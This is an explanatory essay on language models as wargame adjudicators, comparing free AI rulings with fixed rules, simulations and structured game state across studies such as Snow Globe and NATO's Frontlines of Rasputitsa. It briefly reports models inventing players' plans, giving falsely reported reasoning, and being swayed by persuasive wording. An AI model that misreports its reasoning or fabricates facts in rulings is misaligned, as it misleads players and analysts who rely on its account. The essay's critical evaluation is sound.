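# Controls on generative AI as a wargame adjudicator: rules, logs, ruling criteria and human review

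## What a wargame adjudicator does and how a generative model can fail at it

A wargame is an exercise in which people make decisions for the opposing sides of an imagined conflict and deal with the consequences, without moving real forces. *War Gamers' Handbook* (Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues), the US Naval War College's guide for its own staff, uses the analyst Peter Perla's definition, which requires that events both affect the players' decisions and be affected by them. A lecture about a campaign does not meet this condition, because the audience's decisions do not change what is presented. The conflict need not be military. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) includes wargames about political crises, disaster response and technology problems.

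Adjudication means deciding what a player's action achieves, and a ruling is the decision on one action. The adjudicator may be a rulebook, a human umpire or a panel of judges. In some recent games it is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### Who takes part, and why someone must rule

Players usually sit in groups called cells, with one or more cells per side. At the end of a turn, each cell typically fills in a move sheet with its actions, its reasons and the results it intends. The adjudicators read the sheets, decide what happened where the plans interacted, and send back the new situation that starts the next turn. Facilitators keep the cells on schedule, data collectors note the discussion, and an analyst turns the record into a report for the sponsor, which is the command or agency that asked for the game.

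Adjudication takes no judgement when the rules list every kind of move and its consequence, as in chess. Hogan and Brennen call such games quantitative. In the games they call qualitative, players describe in words what they would do, and they can choose anything possible in real life. No rulebook can list the consequences of moves that nobody has thought of yet, so the adjudicator has to work them out during play.

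An adjudicator cannot calculate some outcomes, even when the move is familiar. *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* (Mouat, 2025), a set of slides from the UK Defence Academy, starts with a marksman who hits the target 80 per cent of the time, a figure that an umpire can take straight from the record. At the other end of the scale, it places politics, morale, influence and deeply held beliefs, which it labels "unmeasurable". Speakers at a Naval War College forum made a similar distinction, according to *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022). They found physical attacks relatively easy to rule on, but had no tables for the effect of an information campaign on public opinion. They also had trouble with signals between the sides, because one cell may miss a warning that another thought obvious.

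The adjudicator has a good deal of power. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) quotes the wargame analyst Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator "the dominant player", since whoever decides how moves resolve controls the reality that everyone else sees.

### What a bad ruling costs

The handbook divides games by purpose. Educational games teach, and the College runs one every two months for senior enlisted personnel. Experiential games give people practice at a task. Analytic games are run to gain insight into a problem for someone who may act on it. For example, a 2009 game compared ways of organising command and control, and its results went to the commander of the Pacific Fleet.

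In a training game, a bad ruling may give players a false idea of what works or make them stop trying. Ellison and Shepherd (2025), in *Might wargaming be another instance where "Anything you can do, AI can do better"?*, warn that if the rules change without the players' knowledge, results look arbitrary and players lose heart. Instructors can correct a false lesson in the discussion afterwards. They may also change a result on purpose. When the US Army War College tried language models in a game about an invasion of Taiwan, its staff adjusted some outcomes so that students would have to handle a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship, according to the College's journal War Room (2025).

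The same adjustment in an analytic game would put the umpire's idea into the findings. The sponsor, who often reads the report without having been in the room, cannot easily tell which events came from the players' choices and which from a doubtful early ruling. A Military Operations Research Society working group, cited by Epstein, contrasted valid games with ones that look sound but mislead the decision-maker.

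Not all practitioners give rulings that much weight. Pete Pellegrino told the 2022 forum that anyone who concentrates on the adjudicated result instead of the players' decisions is paying attention to the wrong thing. That is sound advice for the analyst, and it limits the damage a single ruling can do, but it doesn't eliminate that damage because the players' later decisions all respond to the situation that earlier rulings left them in.

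### Rigid, semi-rigid and free; open and closed

Burns and colleagues classify adjudication in the handbook along two axes. One is the amount of discretion that the adjudicator has:

- Under **rigid** adjudication, predetermined rules, data and procedures fix the result. Chess is the handbook's comparison.
- Under **semi-rigid** adjudication, the rules give a starting result, which the lead adjudicator may modify or overrule.
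- Under **free** adjudication, the adjudicator decides by professional judgement, with no starting result from a rule set. The handbook likens this to judging an art show.

Rigid methods leave less room for the umpire's bias but work badly when something unexpected happens. Free methods are simpler to run and more flexible, and the College uses them often because games about whole campaigns depend on expert judgement. Ellison and Shepherd are much warier of free methods, arguing that without predetermined rules a game is decided by chance or by the adjudicators' whim.

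Adjudication also differs in who takes part in the ruling. In closed adjudication, a separate team decides without the players, while in open adjudication the players settle the result among themselves in something like a facilitated discussion. The written explanation matters more in closed adjudication because the players did not hear the argument that led to the result.

Long before computers, Prussian officers argued over whether wargames should rely on fixed rules or an umpire's judgement. The army took up Georg Leopold von Reiswitz's Kriegsspiel ("wargame") in 1812, and in 1824 his son added dice and tables that turned each throw into losses, depending on the troops, the range and the terrain. According to Schuurman's *A Game of Contexts* (2019), by the 1870s officers who had fought in the wars of German unification found this system slow and unrealistic. Klemens Meckel gave the example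 of three platoons attacking two well-placed ones across open ground. Under the tables, the attackers could lose a third of their men and still have a good chance because the numbers were now equal, whereas in a real attack their morale would have suffered long before. Players had also learned to exploit the rules to win, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Distant History (including First Generation war games)*. In 1873 Meckel proposed keeping the dice but letting the umpire choose which column of odds applied. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois went further and dropped the dice, tables and detailed rules. His umpire decided as he saw fit but was supposed to explain his reasons in the discussion afterwards. These "free" games needed very good umpires, and some writers thought ordinary regiments were better off with rigid rules. War Room quotes a complaint from the period that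 there was nobody "who understands how to conduct it rightly".

### The matrix game

The matrix game, a modern wargame format, makes the umpire's reasoning visible and suits language models because almost everything in it is text. A player states something that happens and gives reasons why it should succeed, and the other players give reasons why it might not. Wargaming Miscellany's *28 years later* (2016) records that the American designer Chris Engle worked out the idea in the wargaming journal *The Nugget* in 1988. The name comes from a matrix of cue words that players no longer use.

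Professional Wargaming's *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory game about unrest in an invented city, includes a worked example. The police chief wants to disperse protesters in an industrial zone and offers four reasons why this would succeed, among them experienced officers and light armoured vehicles. The facilitator, who acts as adjudicator here, accepts all four. The other players object that the factories have walls that would keep the vehicles out and that the ground is full of pipes and concrete to throw. The facilitator finds these two objections weak and counts them as one. The police chief adds the net score of plus three to a roll of two ordinary dice and succeeds with a total of 7 or more.

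The facilitator's view of those walls and pipes affects the police chief's chance of success. With no bonus, the chance would be 58 per cent. At plus three, any roll of 4 or more succeeds, a chance of 92 per cent. If the facilitator had counted both objections in full, the bonus would have been plus two and the chance 83 per cent. Each percentage is a ruling's implied probability, the chance of success it gives the action once difficulty and modifier are combined. A roll of 4 would produce a changed outcome, meaning that the same roll succeeds under one ruling and fails under another. The police would disperse the crowd under the facilitator's actual ruling and fail under the stricter one.

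The guide also separates two kinds of support for an argument. Established facts come from the briefings or from earlier successful arguments. Reasonable assumptions, such as that trained police will do better in a fight than unarmed protesters, need no earlier argument. A player who wants the protesters to have firearms must first argue successfully that they obtained some.

### What a language model brings to the job

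A language model writes a passage one piece at a time. At each step it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces, and the software usually picks one partly at random. The same question can therefore get a different answer on the next run, and one different word early in a ruling can change everything after it. Hogan and Brennen set up their system, Snow Globe, so that no two runs of a game come out the same, because they want to see a range of possible outcomes. This variation is a problem for anyone who needs a single dependable ruling. When Epstein gave identical actions to the same AI adjudicator twice, between 3 and 16 per cent of outcomes changed, depending on the model and on how much freedom it had.

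"AI adjudicator" here means the language model, its prompt (the text it receives), its settings and the software that calls it. A change to the prompt, settings or software can change a ruling even if the model stays the same.

Training gives a model a great deal of general knowledge, but the prompt is its only source of information about the current game. If the prompt omits that the players blew up a bridge on turn two, the model may well send a convoy across it on turn six. Snow Globe keeps a running history of the game as a list of text entries and gives it to the model with instructions to combine the players' plans into an account of what happens next. At the Army War College, staff loaded the scenario book and each team's instructions into the model, then uploaded the students' plans every turn.

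A model does not always keep to the facts in its prompt. Hogan and Brennen report that their model's weaker rulings tended either to repeat earlier text or to depart from what the players had said they would do, usually by making up new plans for them. They do not want to stop the model from inventing things entirely, because the same ability lets it add believable riots and accidents that no leader ordered, which a political crisis needs. Snow Globe prompts for such events with the instruction "Include unexpected consequences".

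Fluent writing makes such slips easy to miss. In November 2025, NATO's Joint Warfare Centre let AI run an entire wargame. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the result as having "strong narrative coherence but critical procedural failures".

A model's explanations call for the same caution. When asked why it made a ruling, a model generates its answer by the same process that generated the ruling. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists reasoning that can be "inconsistent and falsely reported" among the known problems of AI tools in wargaming. If a model states the odds before giving its reasons, the written reasons played no part in choosing the odds. They may still be good reasons, and a reader can check them against the rules and the facts of the game, but the reader should treat them as an argument for the ruling rather than a record of how the model reached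 it.

### Two faults

**An inconsistent ruling treats like cases differently.** Suppose that on turn two Blue sends a crew to repair a port crane under drone attack, and the adjudicator gives it a 60 per cent chance of success. On turn four Red sends an equally skilled crew to repair an identical crane under the same kind of attack, and the adjudicator gives it 35 per cent. These rulings are inconsistent across players and turns. A model can also be inconsistent across runs, for example if the software submits Blue's repair twice and the model returns 60 per cent and then 35.

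The error is assigning different odds to cases that are alike. If Red's crew had lost its tools on turn three, a lower chance of success would be correct. One repair can also succeed and another fail at the same odds, because the dice are meant to produce that variation.

**A ruling is unjustifiable if it cannot be traced to a rule, an established fact or a stated reason.** Suppose a player orders ferries to evacuate a town. The briefing describes a calm sea and no enemy within range, the rules don't cover evacuations, and the adjudicator gives a 25 per cent chance of success without explanation. That leaves no reasoning for the player to dispute or the analyst to report. Human umpires make such rulings too. Epstein cites earlier work on wargame failures that calls this the "hand wave", in which events break the game's own rules because the umpires have not kept track of their assumptions.

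Giving a reason for a ruling does not always justify it, because the model may have made up the facts behind the reason. For example, the adjudicator might explain that the harbour is mined when no briefing, rule or earlier ruling put mines there. The matrix game's test is useful here because it requires a reason to rest on an established fact or a reasonable assumption, and mines in a peaceful harbour are neither.

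Either fault can occur without the other. The adjudicator might give the ferries 25 per cent on every one of a hundred runs, citing the same imaginary mines each time, which would be consistent but unjustified. The two crane rulings could be inconsistent even though each is justified. Suppose the rules allow a bonus for a skilled crew and a penalty for working under attack, and leave the size of both to the adjudicator. The turn-two ruling gives a large bonus and a small penalty, the turn-four ruling does the reverse, and each cites the rule it applied. Someone reading either ruling alone would find nothing wrong with it, and would see the inconsistency only by comparing the two.

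## The case for letting the model rule freely

Under free adjudication, the model reads the players' moves and writes what happens. In the US Army War College's first trial, according to War Room, the model received no criteria and chose its own. Supporters of free rulings point out that open-ended games have no official answers to check a ruling against. If a government offers tax relief to a breakaway province, nobody can look up whether the province accepts. Hogan and Brennen argue that the outcome of any complicated event depends on many small details, and that a simulation contains only some of them, so it is unreasonable to expect a single correct result.

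Another argument for free rulings is that they leave room for discovery. A table of results contains only what its author already believed about the conflict, so players can learn how those beliefs combine but will never meet an effect the author left out. Epstein cites a warning from Stephen Downes-Martin that methods which assume we already understand a situation "preclude the discovery of insights". A sponsor who did understand it would have little need for an open-ended game. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 studies of AI in wargames, treats the adjudicator's creative freedom as part of what makes a game open-ended. By that definition, a rulebook makes the game less open even if the players can still try anything.

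Free rulings have a weakness in a human game, which is usually played only once, because the sponsor sees one umpire's judgement and can't tell how else the game might have gone. A model can replay the game within minutes. Hogan and Brennen simulated a tabletop exercise in under a minute on a home computer's graphics card, while a small group of people might need twenty minutes or more to play it. Supporters therefore treat the differences between runs as information about what could happen.

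### How Snow Globe produces a ruling

Snow Globe, which IQT Labs released in 2024, shows the approach in its plainest form, although the models of that time are now far out of date. IQT Labs belongs to In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. The software has a control agent, which is a language model doing the moderator's job, and player agents, each with a written persona. A move works as follows:

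1. The control sends each player the shared history of the game and asks what they do in response. If one side should know less, the designer can give it a separate, incomplete history.
2. Each player writes a plan without seeing the other's.
3. The control passes the history and the plans to the model with the instruction "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month".
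4. The prompt also carries the line asking for unexpected consequences.
5. The resulting narrative joins the history and becomes the situation for the next move.

The instructions don't mention odds, dice, rules or reasons. In the published example, two invented nuclear powers, Azuristan and Crimsonia, are in dispute over Tyriana, a province of Azuristan whose leaders have declared independence and want to join Crimsonia. Both heads of government have orders to avoid war. Azuristan's president plans talks, economic incentives for the province and tighter border security. Crimsonia's premier plans diplomacy and support for the province. The model then rules that "several key leaders within Tyriana defect to Azuristan".

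The defections are a useful surprise for a planner, because provincial leaders do change sides and a designer might not have thought of it. They are less satisfactory as a ruling, because the scenario suggests the leaders would not defect. Azuristan's incentives might explain why they did, but the narrative doesn't make that connection, so anyone playing Crimsonia would have no reasoning to dispute.

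Hogan and Brennen defended this kind of invention, even though their weaker rulings included made-up player plans. They argued that a model that never hallucinated, or produced unsupported content, would create more problems than it solved. Writing a plan for an imaginary president and working out its consequences both require invention.

The argument for free rulings is right about gaps in the scenario. Somebody has to decide whether there is a riot in the capital, and the answer isn't in any document, so the adjudicator must be free to invent one. But a player's plan is already in the game's history, so a ruling that substitutes another plan is a factual error. The freedom to fill gaps doesn't justify that error, which a simple comparison with the player's text could catch.

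### Twenty runs for each pair of leaders

Hogan and Brennen tested whether personas affected the outcome by running the Tyriana crisis 20 times for each of three pairings. Each run had a single move covering one year. A "dove" had instructions to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" put national aims first even if that required a war. The last column of the table gives a 95 per cent interval (calculated here by Wilson's method), roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count.

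| Azuristan | Crimsonia | Runs with armed conflict | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dove | Dove | 1 of 20 | 1 to 24 per cent |
| Dove | Hawk | 4 of 20 | 8 to 42 per cent |
| Hawk | Hawk | 14 of 20 | 48 to 85 per cent |

The four wars in 20 runs in the middle row could come from a set-up that produces war as rarely as one time in twelve or as often as two times in five. The count also does not show that replacing one dove with a hawk made any difference. If it made none, chance would still produce a gap as large as the one between 1 and 4 wars about a third of the time. Chance is much less likely to produce the jump to 14, so the experiment does support its main claim that the leaders' instructions affect the outcome. Hogan and Brennen themselves warned against putting much faith in the raw probabilities.

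Some studies still use small samples. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tested how language models choose military targets, used 30 simulations per model, ten for each of three regions. If 2 of 10 runs ended in war, that result would be consistent with any rate from 6 to 51 per cent. More runs would narrow the range. If 200 of 1,000 runs ended in war, it would be 18 to 23 per cent.

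Snow Globe's developers have since concentrated on people working with AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that In-Q-Tel and the CIA held in April 2025, in which six people tackled a geopolitical crisis with AI assistants. A rehearsal on Mistral 7B, a small model, had frustrated some participants, so the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o. They also connected Snow Globe to a dataset of 496 historical crises. Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average, and three-quarters said their assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered. These answers concern the assistants and the overall experience, so they provide little evidence about the quality of the rulings. The article still defends invention in adjudication as "hallucination with purpose".

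### The arguments for access and scale

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, made an early case for wider access to wargaming in *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, which was online by April 2024. CSIS puts the cost of a typical US government game at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and complains that outsiders often can't see how a game worked or who paid for it. Building scenarios by hand is also expensive, and design teams tend to choose the worst terrain and the most frightening enemy, so every scenario leads to war. With AI writing scenarios and playing roles, an analyst could run several games from different starting points for the price of one, and academics and ordinary citizens could run their own.

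The essay also calls for replication standards, including an inventory of the prompts. If the model rules freely, nobody will get the same game twice, so replication would have to mean that the same prompts give a similar spread of results.

In Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), the Australian practitioner James Moorhouse proposes running a scenario thousands of times before anyone plays it, with different starting conditions, enemy actions and dice rolls. People would then play a few well-designed games to examine the branches that matter. Moorhouse thinks much of what practitioners call best practice was about cost, because they could afford only one game with one group. CSIS's *Red Kraken*, also from 2026, urges Congress to fund games with AI agents and to test draft laws against an AI adversary.

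These are good arguments for running more games, but a designer can do that without free rulings. *Red Kraken* is named after an AI agent that played Beijing against members of Congress in July 2026. Each side placed tokens on ten possible targets, such as ports and freight rail. The agent chose its attacks, but under a fixed rule a side won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Johns Hopkins APL (2025), a US research laboratory, connected a language model to an established military simulation. The model wrote the plans and the simulation worked out their results. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, by Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, describes a German prototype in which a model plays the opponent and writes news reports, while cards and scores determine the results. Moorhouse, in Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't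 do in a wargame* (2026), has AI draft rulings but leaves the decision to a person.

The case for free rulings therefore rests on the earlier arguments that nobody can write rules for everything players might try and that rules hide what their author did not expect.

### What makes one run differ from another

Suppose war breaks out in 4 runs out of 20. At least three things could have differed between those runs and the other 16.

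One is chance in the world, such as a storm or a late warning. This is the uncertainty that a sponsor wants to understand. Joseph Chretien, a retired US Army officer, studied this kind of chance in a logistics board game. In *What Happened When I Ran My Sustainment Wargame 1,000 Times?* (2026), he explains that he used AI-assisted coding and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a program applies the same rules on every run but draws new chance events.

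The AI players may also have made different choices. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, put language models in charge of four companies in a supply chain, with the rules fixed in code. She repeated some games with the same prompts and customer demand. In one pair of games with no technical failures, a measure of how much the supplier's orders swung was 8 in one game and 134 in the other, a difference that came only from the models' choices. Small early differences had grown as they passed along the chain. The players' choices also depend on which model is used. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found GPT-5 and Gemini highly prone to conflict in its baseline game and Sonnet strongly cooperative.

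Finally, the adjudicator may have ruled differently on the same plans. In Epstein's test of free rulings, such differences changed 14 to 16 per cent of outcomes.

Snow Globe's 20 runs mix all of these together. It has no dice, so even the storms and riots come from the model's random choice of words. A designer could start to separate them by saving the 20 pairs of plans and having the control rule on each pair 20 times, for 400 rulings. Eighty of these might end in war. If four pairs lead to war every time and the other 16 never do, the leaders' plans decide the outcome. If every pair leads to war in about four of its 20 rulings, the plans make no difference and the adjudicator acts like a weighted die. The original experiment had only one ruling per pair, so it could have produced four wars in 20 runs in either case.

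To separate chance in the world from the adjudicator's noise, the designer would also have to list possible events with their odds, roll for them before the ruling, and put the results in the prompt. Repeated rulings on the same plans and events would then show the adjudicator's noise, and changing only the events would show how much they matter. In a longer game, each repeat should start from a saved position so that earlier rulings don't affect the comparison. Supporters of free rulings would have to give up some of that freedom, since somebody must write down what can happen and how likely it is.

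Money is not much of an obstacle, since Amar's whole pilot cost less than a dollar in model fees. The pilot also showed that failed calls can be a source of variation. In the first round, 22 of one model's 288 calls failed, and the software recorded each failure as a decision to order nothing. A ruling that breaks off halfway could likewise be counted as "no war".

A few runs can easily leave the cause of escalation unclear, as League and Dawson (2026) show in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*. Their AI-played nuclear powers avoided war until the designers gave one side an explicit goal of settling a border dispute on its own terms. Earlier studies found much more escalation, but they differed from this one in more than one way, including the use of menus instead of free-form moves. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs on one fixed version of a model, varying the goals and the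 type of move.

### Exploring without defending each ruling

A supporter can reply that exploration doesn't need these rates. A planner who wants to know what could go wrong needs a range of outcomes, and one believable run may reveal a path to war that nobody had considered. The planner has to judge whether the story could happen, but doesn't have to defend it as the right ruling on those moves. Under Moorhouse's plan, people would also play through the important branches before anyone relied on them.

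This is a good reply, as long as the analyst reports possibilities and not probabilities. But someone has to pick a few branches from thousands of runs, and picking the most common ones treats their frequency as a probability. Picking those with the worst consequences avoids this.

The range may also be narrower than one would expect from the number of runs. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened. Repetition does not remove a bias that every run shares. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of the research organisation RAND consider it relatively sound to do many quick AI runs on familiar topics and game systems, because analysts can check the results against other work. They see greater risk in unfamiliar questions. This weakens the case for free rulings, which have most to offer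 on those questions.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts the value of a collection of endings. In her experience, good designers care more about how people reach decisions than about how the game ends. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, writing for War on the Rocks in April 2026, likewise argue that games between language models reveal little about a nuclear conflict under human control. Both objections are mainly to AI players, so a designer can address them by using human players and keeping the model as adjudicator.

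A game with human players is harder to repeat. The model can still rule on a team's move a hundred times, and the spread of rulings may help the analyst, but the players need one result before they can take their next turn. If the port crane works in 60 of those rulings and stays broken in 40, someone still has to tell Blue whether it can unload its ships.

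## The case for letting fixed rules decide

A fixed rule could decide in one step whether Blue repairs its port crane. If the rules give a skilled crew under drone attack a 60 per cent chance of finishing a repair, the software rolls the dice and Blue learns whether it can unload its ships. Red's equally skilled crew gets the same chance on turn four. Supporters of this approach want code, a table or a simulation to decide every result. The language model would turn a player's words into a legal move, look up rules or explain the outcome, but would not decide the result.

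The main attraction of fixed rules is consistency. Epstein did not repeat his rulebook's rulings because "a rule gives the same ruling twice". Air Force Reserve Command lists "repeatable adjudication" among the benefits of WarMatrix, a system the US Air Force tried out in its GE 26 wargame. A fixed rule is also easy to check, since a player who doubts the crane ruling can read the rule and redo the sum. Fixed rules can be quick as well. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, from the US defence information centre CSIAC, points out that many hobby games need no referee because the game system makes the final ruling, although this saves time only if people can enter moves and get results quickly.

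An umpire can manage the failures of fixed rules more easily than those of generative AI, because a bad entry in a table gives the same bad result every time, so someone can find it and correct it once. *Dangers and Benefits of Generative AI use in Wargaming* (Booth, 2025), a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories, distinguishes the two kinds of failure. An older "expert system" uses a rules engine to perform the tasks people taught it, and it takes wrong actions when it fails. Generative AI creates content that resembles its training data, and when it fails, that content is inaccurate.

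### From a player's sentence to a result

*Designing A Generative AI Platform For Tactical Training Of Junior Officers*, a proposal in The Defence Horizon Journal, relies on keeping the state of the game outside the model, because over several turns a model may lose information, reinterpret earlier decisions and gradually ignore its initial constraints. A separate system tracks units, resources and time, while the model plays the opponent and tells the player what has changed.

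Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, describe a working version for role-playing games. Each town, character and quest has its own file in JSON, a text format that people and programs can both read. The model proposes changes to the files, and other software decides whether to accept them. In a wargame, the same approach could work like this:

1. Before play, the designers write the rules as data: the kinds of move, what each one requires and its odds.
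2. A player types "Send the fuel convoy over the north bridge tonight".
3. The software finds the records for the convoy, the bridge and the road, and puts them in the prompt. The model works from the current files instead of whatever remains of an old conversation.
4. The model returns a structured move that names the unit, the action, the route and the time.
5. The software checks the move. Huang and colleagues use three tests: whether the change fits the schema (a template of permitted fields and values), whether this player may change that record, and whether the rules allow it. If the players blew up the bridge on turn two, its file says "destroyed", and the software rejects the move.
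6. If the move is legal but could fail, the software rolls the dice and applies the rule.
7. The software updates the files and adds the change to a log.
8. The model receives the final result and describes it to the players.

The model has to write the narrative last, after the software has saved the result. In the system that Huang and colleagues built, the model writes the story and proposes the change in the same reply, so the prose exists before the software has approved anything. Nothing checks the prose afterwards either. In one 24-turn session, a character's missing finger moved between the left hand and the right because no file recorded which hand it was. That error does little harm in a fantasy game, but a wargame report that wrongly mentions a second damaged frigate could change Red's next plan. A model that writes after the result is saved can still describe it inaccurately but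 can't alter it. Players can catch an inaccurate description if they also see the map and the list of losses.

The format check is necessary because models do not always return output in the structure the software requires. In the German prototype by Weller and colleagues, GPT-3.5 sometimes failed to do so, and the developers had to write code to handle the errors. Newer models can produce structured output reliably, but a correctly formatted reply can still name the wrong bridge. Weller and colleagues concluded that language models should have supporting roles and not "complex, game-determining functionalities". In their own game, code can decide whether the defender has won without any judgement. The defender must hold at least four of seven locations after ten rounds, keep morale and communications above 30 per cent, and never run out of resources.

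### One action under a published rule

The Long Game Project, Epstein's wargaming consultancy, uses a rule short enough to work through by hand. A player describes an action, states its chance of success, and lists the points for and against it. The stated chance sets the difficulty, which is the number that a 20-sided die has to reach:

difficulty = round((100 − stated per cent) / 5) + 1

The formula divides by 5 because each face of the 20-sided die has a 5 per cent chance of coming up. For stated odds of 60 per cent, it gives (100 − 60) / 5 + 1 = 9. Twelve of the 20 faces show 9 or more, so with no modifier the player has exactly the stated 60 per cent chance.

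The modifier is the number of pros minus the number of cons, limited to between −3 and +3, plus any adjustment for resources. Suppose the player has four pros and two cons, for a modifier of +2. The action succeeds if the roll plus 2 reaches 9, so the die must show 7 or more. Fourteen faces do, which makes the implied probability 70 per cent. For any other action, the conversion is:

implied probability = (21 − difficulty + modifier) / 20

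The chance of success always stays between 5 and 95 per cent, because a 1 on the die always fails and a 20 always succeeds. The table shows the chance the rule gives for three claims.

| Stated odds | Difficulty | Chance at −3 | Chance at 0 | Chance at +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 15 | 15 per cent | 30 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 9 | 45 per cent | 60 per cent | 75 per cent |
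| 90 per cent | 3 | 75 per cent | 90 per cent | 95 per cent |

The table also shows how to cheat. A player who claims 90 per cent instead of 60 gains 30 points without penalty, and does as well with the worst modifier as an honest player does with the best. Listing the same advantage twice in different words, such as "experienced crew" and "well-trained crew", adds another 5 points until the modifier reaches its limit, because the rule only counts pros.

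In the 378 actions that Epstein studied, the players' stated odds averaged 58.5 per cent, while the odds set by the rule averaged 74.3 per cent. The formula returns the player's own figure when the modifier is zero, so nearly all of that gap must come from modifiers. These players were fixed scripts and were not exaggerating to win, but people who knew the formula would have good reason to exaggerate.

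Epstein acknowledges that this stretches the usual meaning of rigid adjudication. The Naval War College's rigid method uses tables built from data that do not depend on the player's claims. For the crane, a designer could take the 60 per cent from repair records and remove the temptation. This works less well when a player tries to persuade a provincial governor to change sides, because there are few records and somebody has to judge the claim.

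### Frontlines of Rasputitsa

The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's AI-only wargame, which produced a coherent story but had procedural failures, was the first phase of a longer experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa, held in Stavanger on 28 November 2025. Staff tested language models as adjudicators, player assistants, faction leaders and scenario writers.

In the second phase, people and AI played together, and the AI helped adjudicate, explain rules and interpret what players meant. It taught the game well but carried out the game's procedures inaccurately. The staff then ran another cooperative game with the rules in structured formats and schemas, and reported "significant improvements in rule compliance and adjudication clarity".

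The centre's article gives no error counts and does not name the models, so readers cannot tell how large the improvement was. The retest was also the second cooperative run, so some of the gain may have come from practice or other changes between the games. A cleaner test would give one model the same set of moves twice, once with the rules in ordinary prose and once in the structured format, and count the errors.

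Even with good numbers, the retest would support only part of the case for fixed rules. The AI was still helping to apply the rules in the final phase, so the improvement supports writing rules as data, however they are applied. The second phase is better evidence for letting code decide, because an assistant that explains a rule well but then applies it wrongly should be used only to explain rules.

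### A simulation as the referee

Designers who already have a military simulation can use it in place of a rulebook. The GenWar Sim project at Johns Hopkins APL relies on AFSIM, a simulation framework that many US defence analysts use. According to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools* (2025), a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up an AFSIM scenario. GenWar's chatbot turns a plain-English request into inputs within minutes, and AFSIM rejects any that make no sense. Andrew Mara of APL gave the example of model output in which 16 aircraft land on the moon.

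APL also built SAGE, a system in which chatbots can take any role, including the adjudicator's. James Miller of APL told a conference that its all-AI mode "loves to go off the rails", though he thought the strange results could still give people ideas.

AFSIM can catch an impossible order, but it can't tell when the chatbot has misunderstood the commander. If a commander says "hold fire unless attacked" and the chatbot enters "fire at will", AFSIM will run the order because it is physically possible. The chatbot may also translate the same sentence differently on two runs, so the game can treat like cases differently even though the simulation is consistent. Having the player confirm the translated order before it runs would catch many of these errors. Designers could also submit a set of test orders several times and compare the resulting inputs.

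Even when simulators calculate the outcomes, a language model can bring judgement back in afterwards. In *A Computer-Assisted Multi-Domain Operations Wargaming Concept*, Muurmans, Bezemer and Toubman (2025) describe a design from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre in which a language model sends players' orders to separate simulators for areas such as cyber operations and social media. They say that the model does not directly influence the simulated world and that the software checks the format of its output. But the model also writes the enemy's plan, updates the central database, and looks for secondary effects that the simulators did not report. It then scores the turn from −1 to 1. In their example, Country A closes its waters to commercial shipping, and the debrief shows +1 for the military operation and −1 for the damage to the local economy. No simulator produced either score,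 so the model is adjudicating if players plan their next turn around them.

### Explaining a result the model didn't decide

A UK study tested whether a language model could help an analyst understand the result of a simulated battle and what caused it, a safer job than deciding the result. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, published by the government's defence laboratory in July 2025, describes six months of work with the consultancy Frazer-Nash on Command: Modern Operations, a commercial battle simulation that produces large amounts of data. The model ran on local hardware, which Frazer-Nash's *How large language models could change the game in battlefield simulation* (2025) describes as more private than ChatGPT but less powerful. The team combined the model with retrieval, in which software finds relevant passages in the files and adds them to the prompt.

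The team tried a set of use cases in two phases and built a tool to measure the accuracy and reliability of the model's answers. Frazer-Nash calls the outcome "a resounding yes", but neither organisation's account gives the scores or explains how the tool checked the answers. Frazer-Nash's enthusiasm is weak evidence because it did the work itself.

The task allows good measurement of the model's accuracy. Questions such as which missile sank the frigate have an answer in the simulation's records, so a checker can mark the model right or wrong. Questions about causes are harder to check. If the model says that Blue lost because its radar aircraft was shot down early, an analyst would have to rerun the battle several times with the aircraft intact and see whether Blue still lost. In both cases, a wrong explanation can mislead the analyst but cannot change who won.

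### Moves the rules don't cover

Huang and colleagues use a finite list of actions, such as move, speak and give, and admit that their rules are necessarily incomplete. Suppose a wargame player wants to buy up the local fishing fleet and use it to carry troops. The software can refuse, which punishes a clever idea, or the model can match the plan to the nearest action on the list. That might be "purchase", "requisition" or "move by sea", each with different odds. Even with fixed dice and tables, the model would be making a ruling when it chose which table to use.

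Even deciding whether a move needs a roll takes judgement. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) isolates this decision in a horror role-playing game. A model reads the situation and the player's statement, then decides whether the action needs a dice roll or succeeds automatically. The researchers also rewrite the same intention in three persuasive styles to see whether wording alone can mislead the model. A wargame player might similarly write that "my veteran engineers simply reopen the port". If the model is swayed by "simply", it will let the action succeed without a roll. Designers can prevent this by listing in code the actions that always need one.

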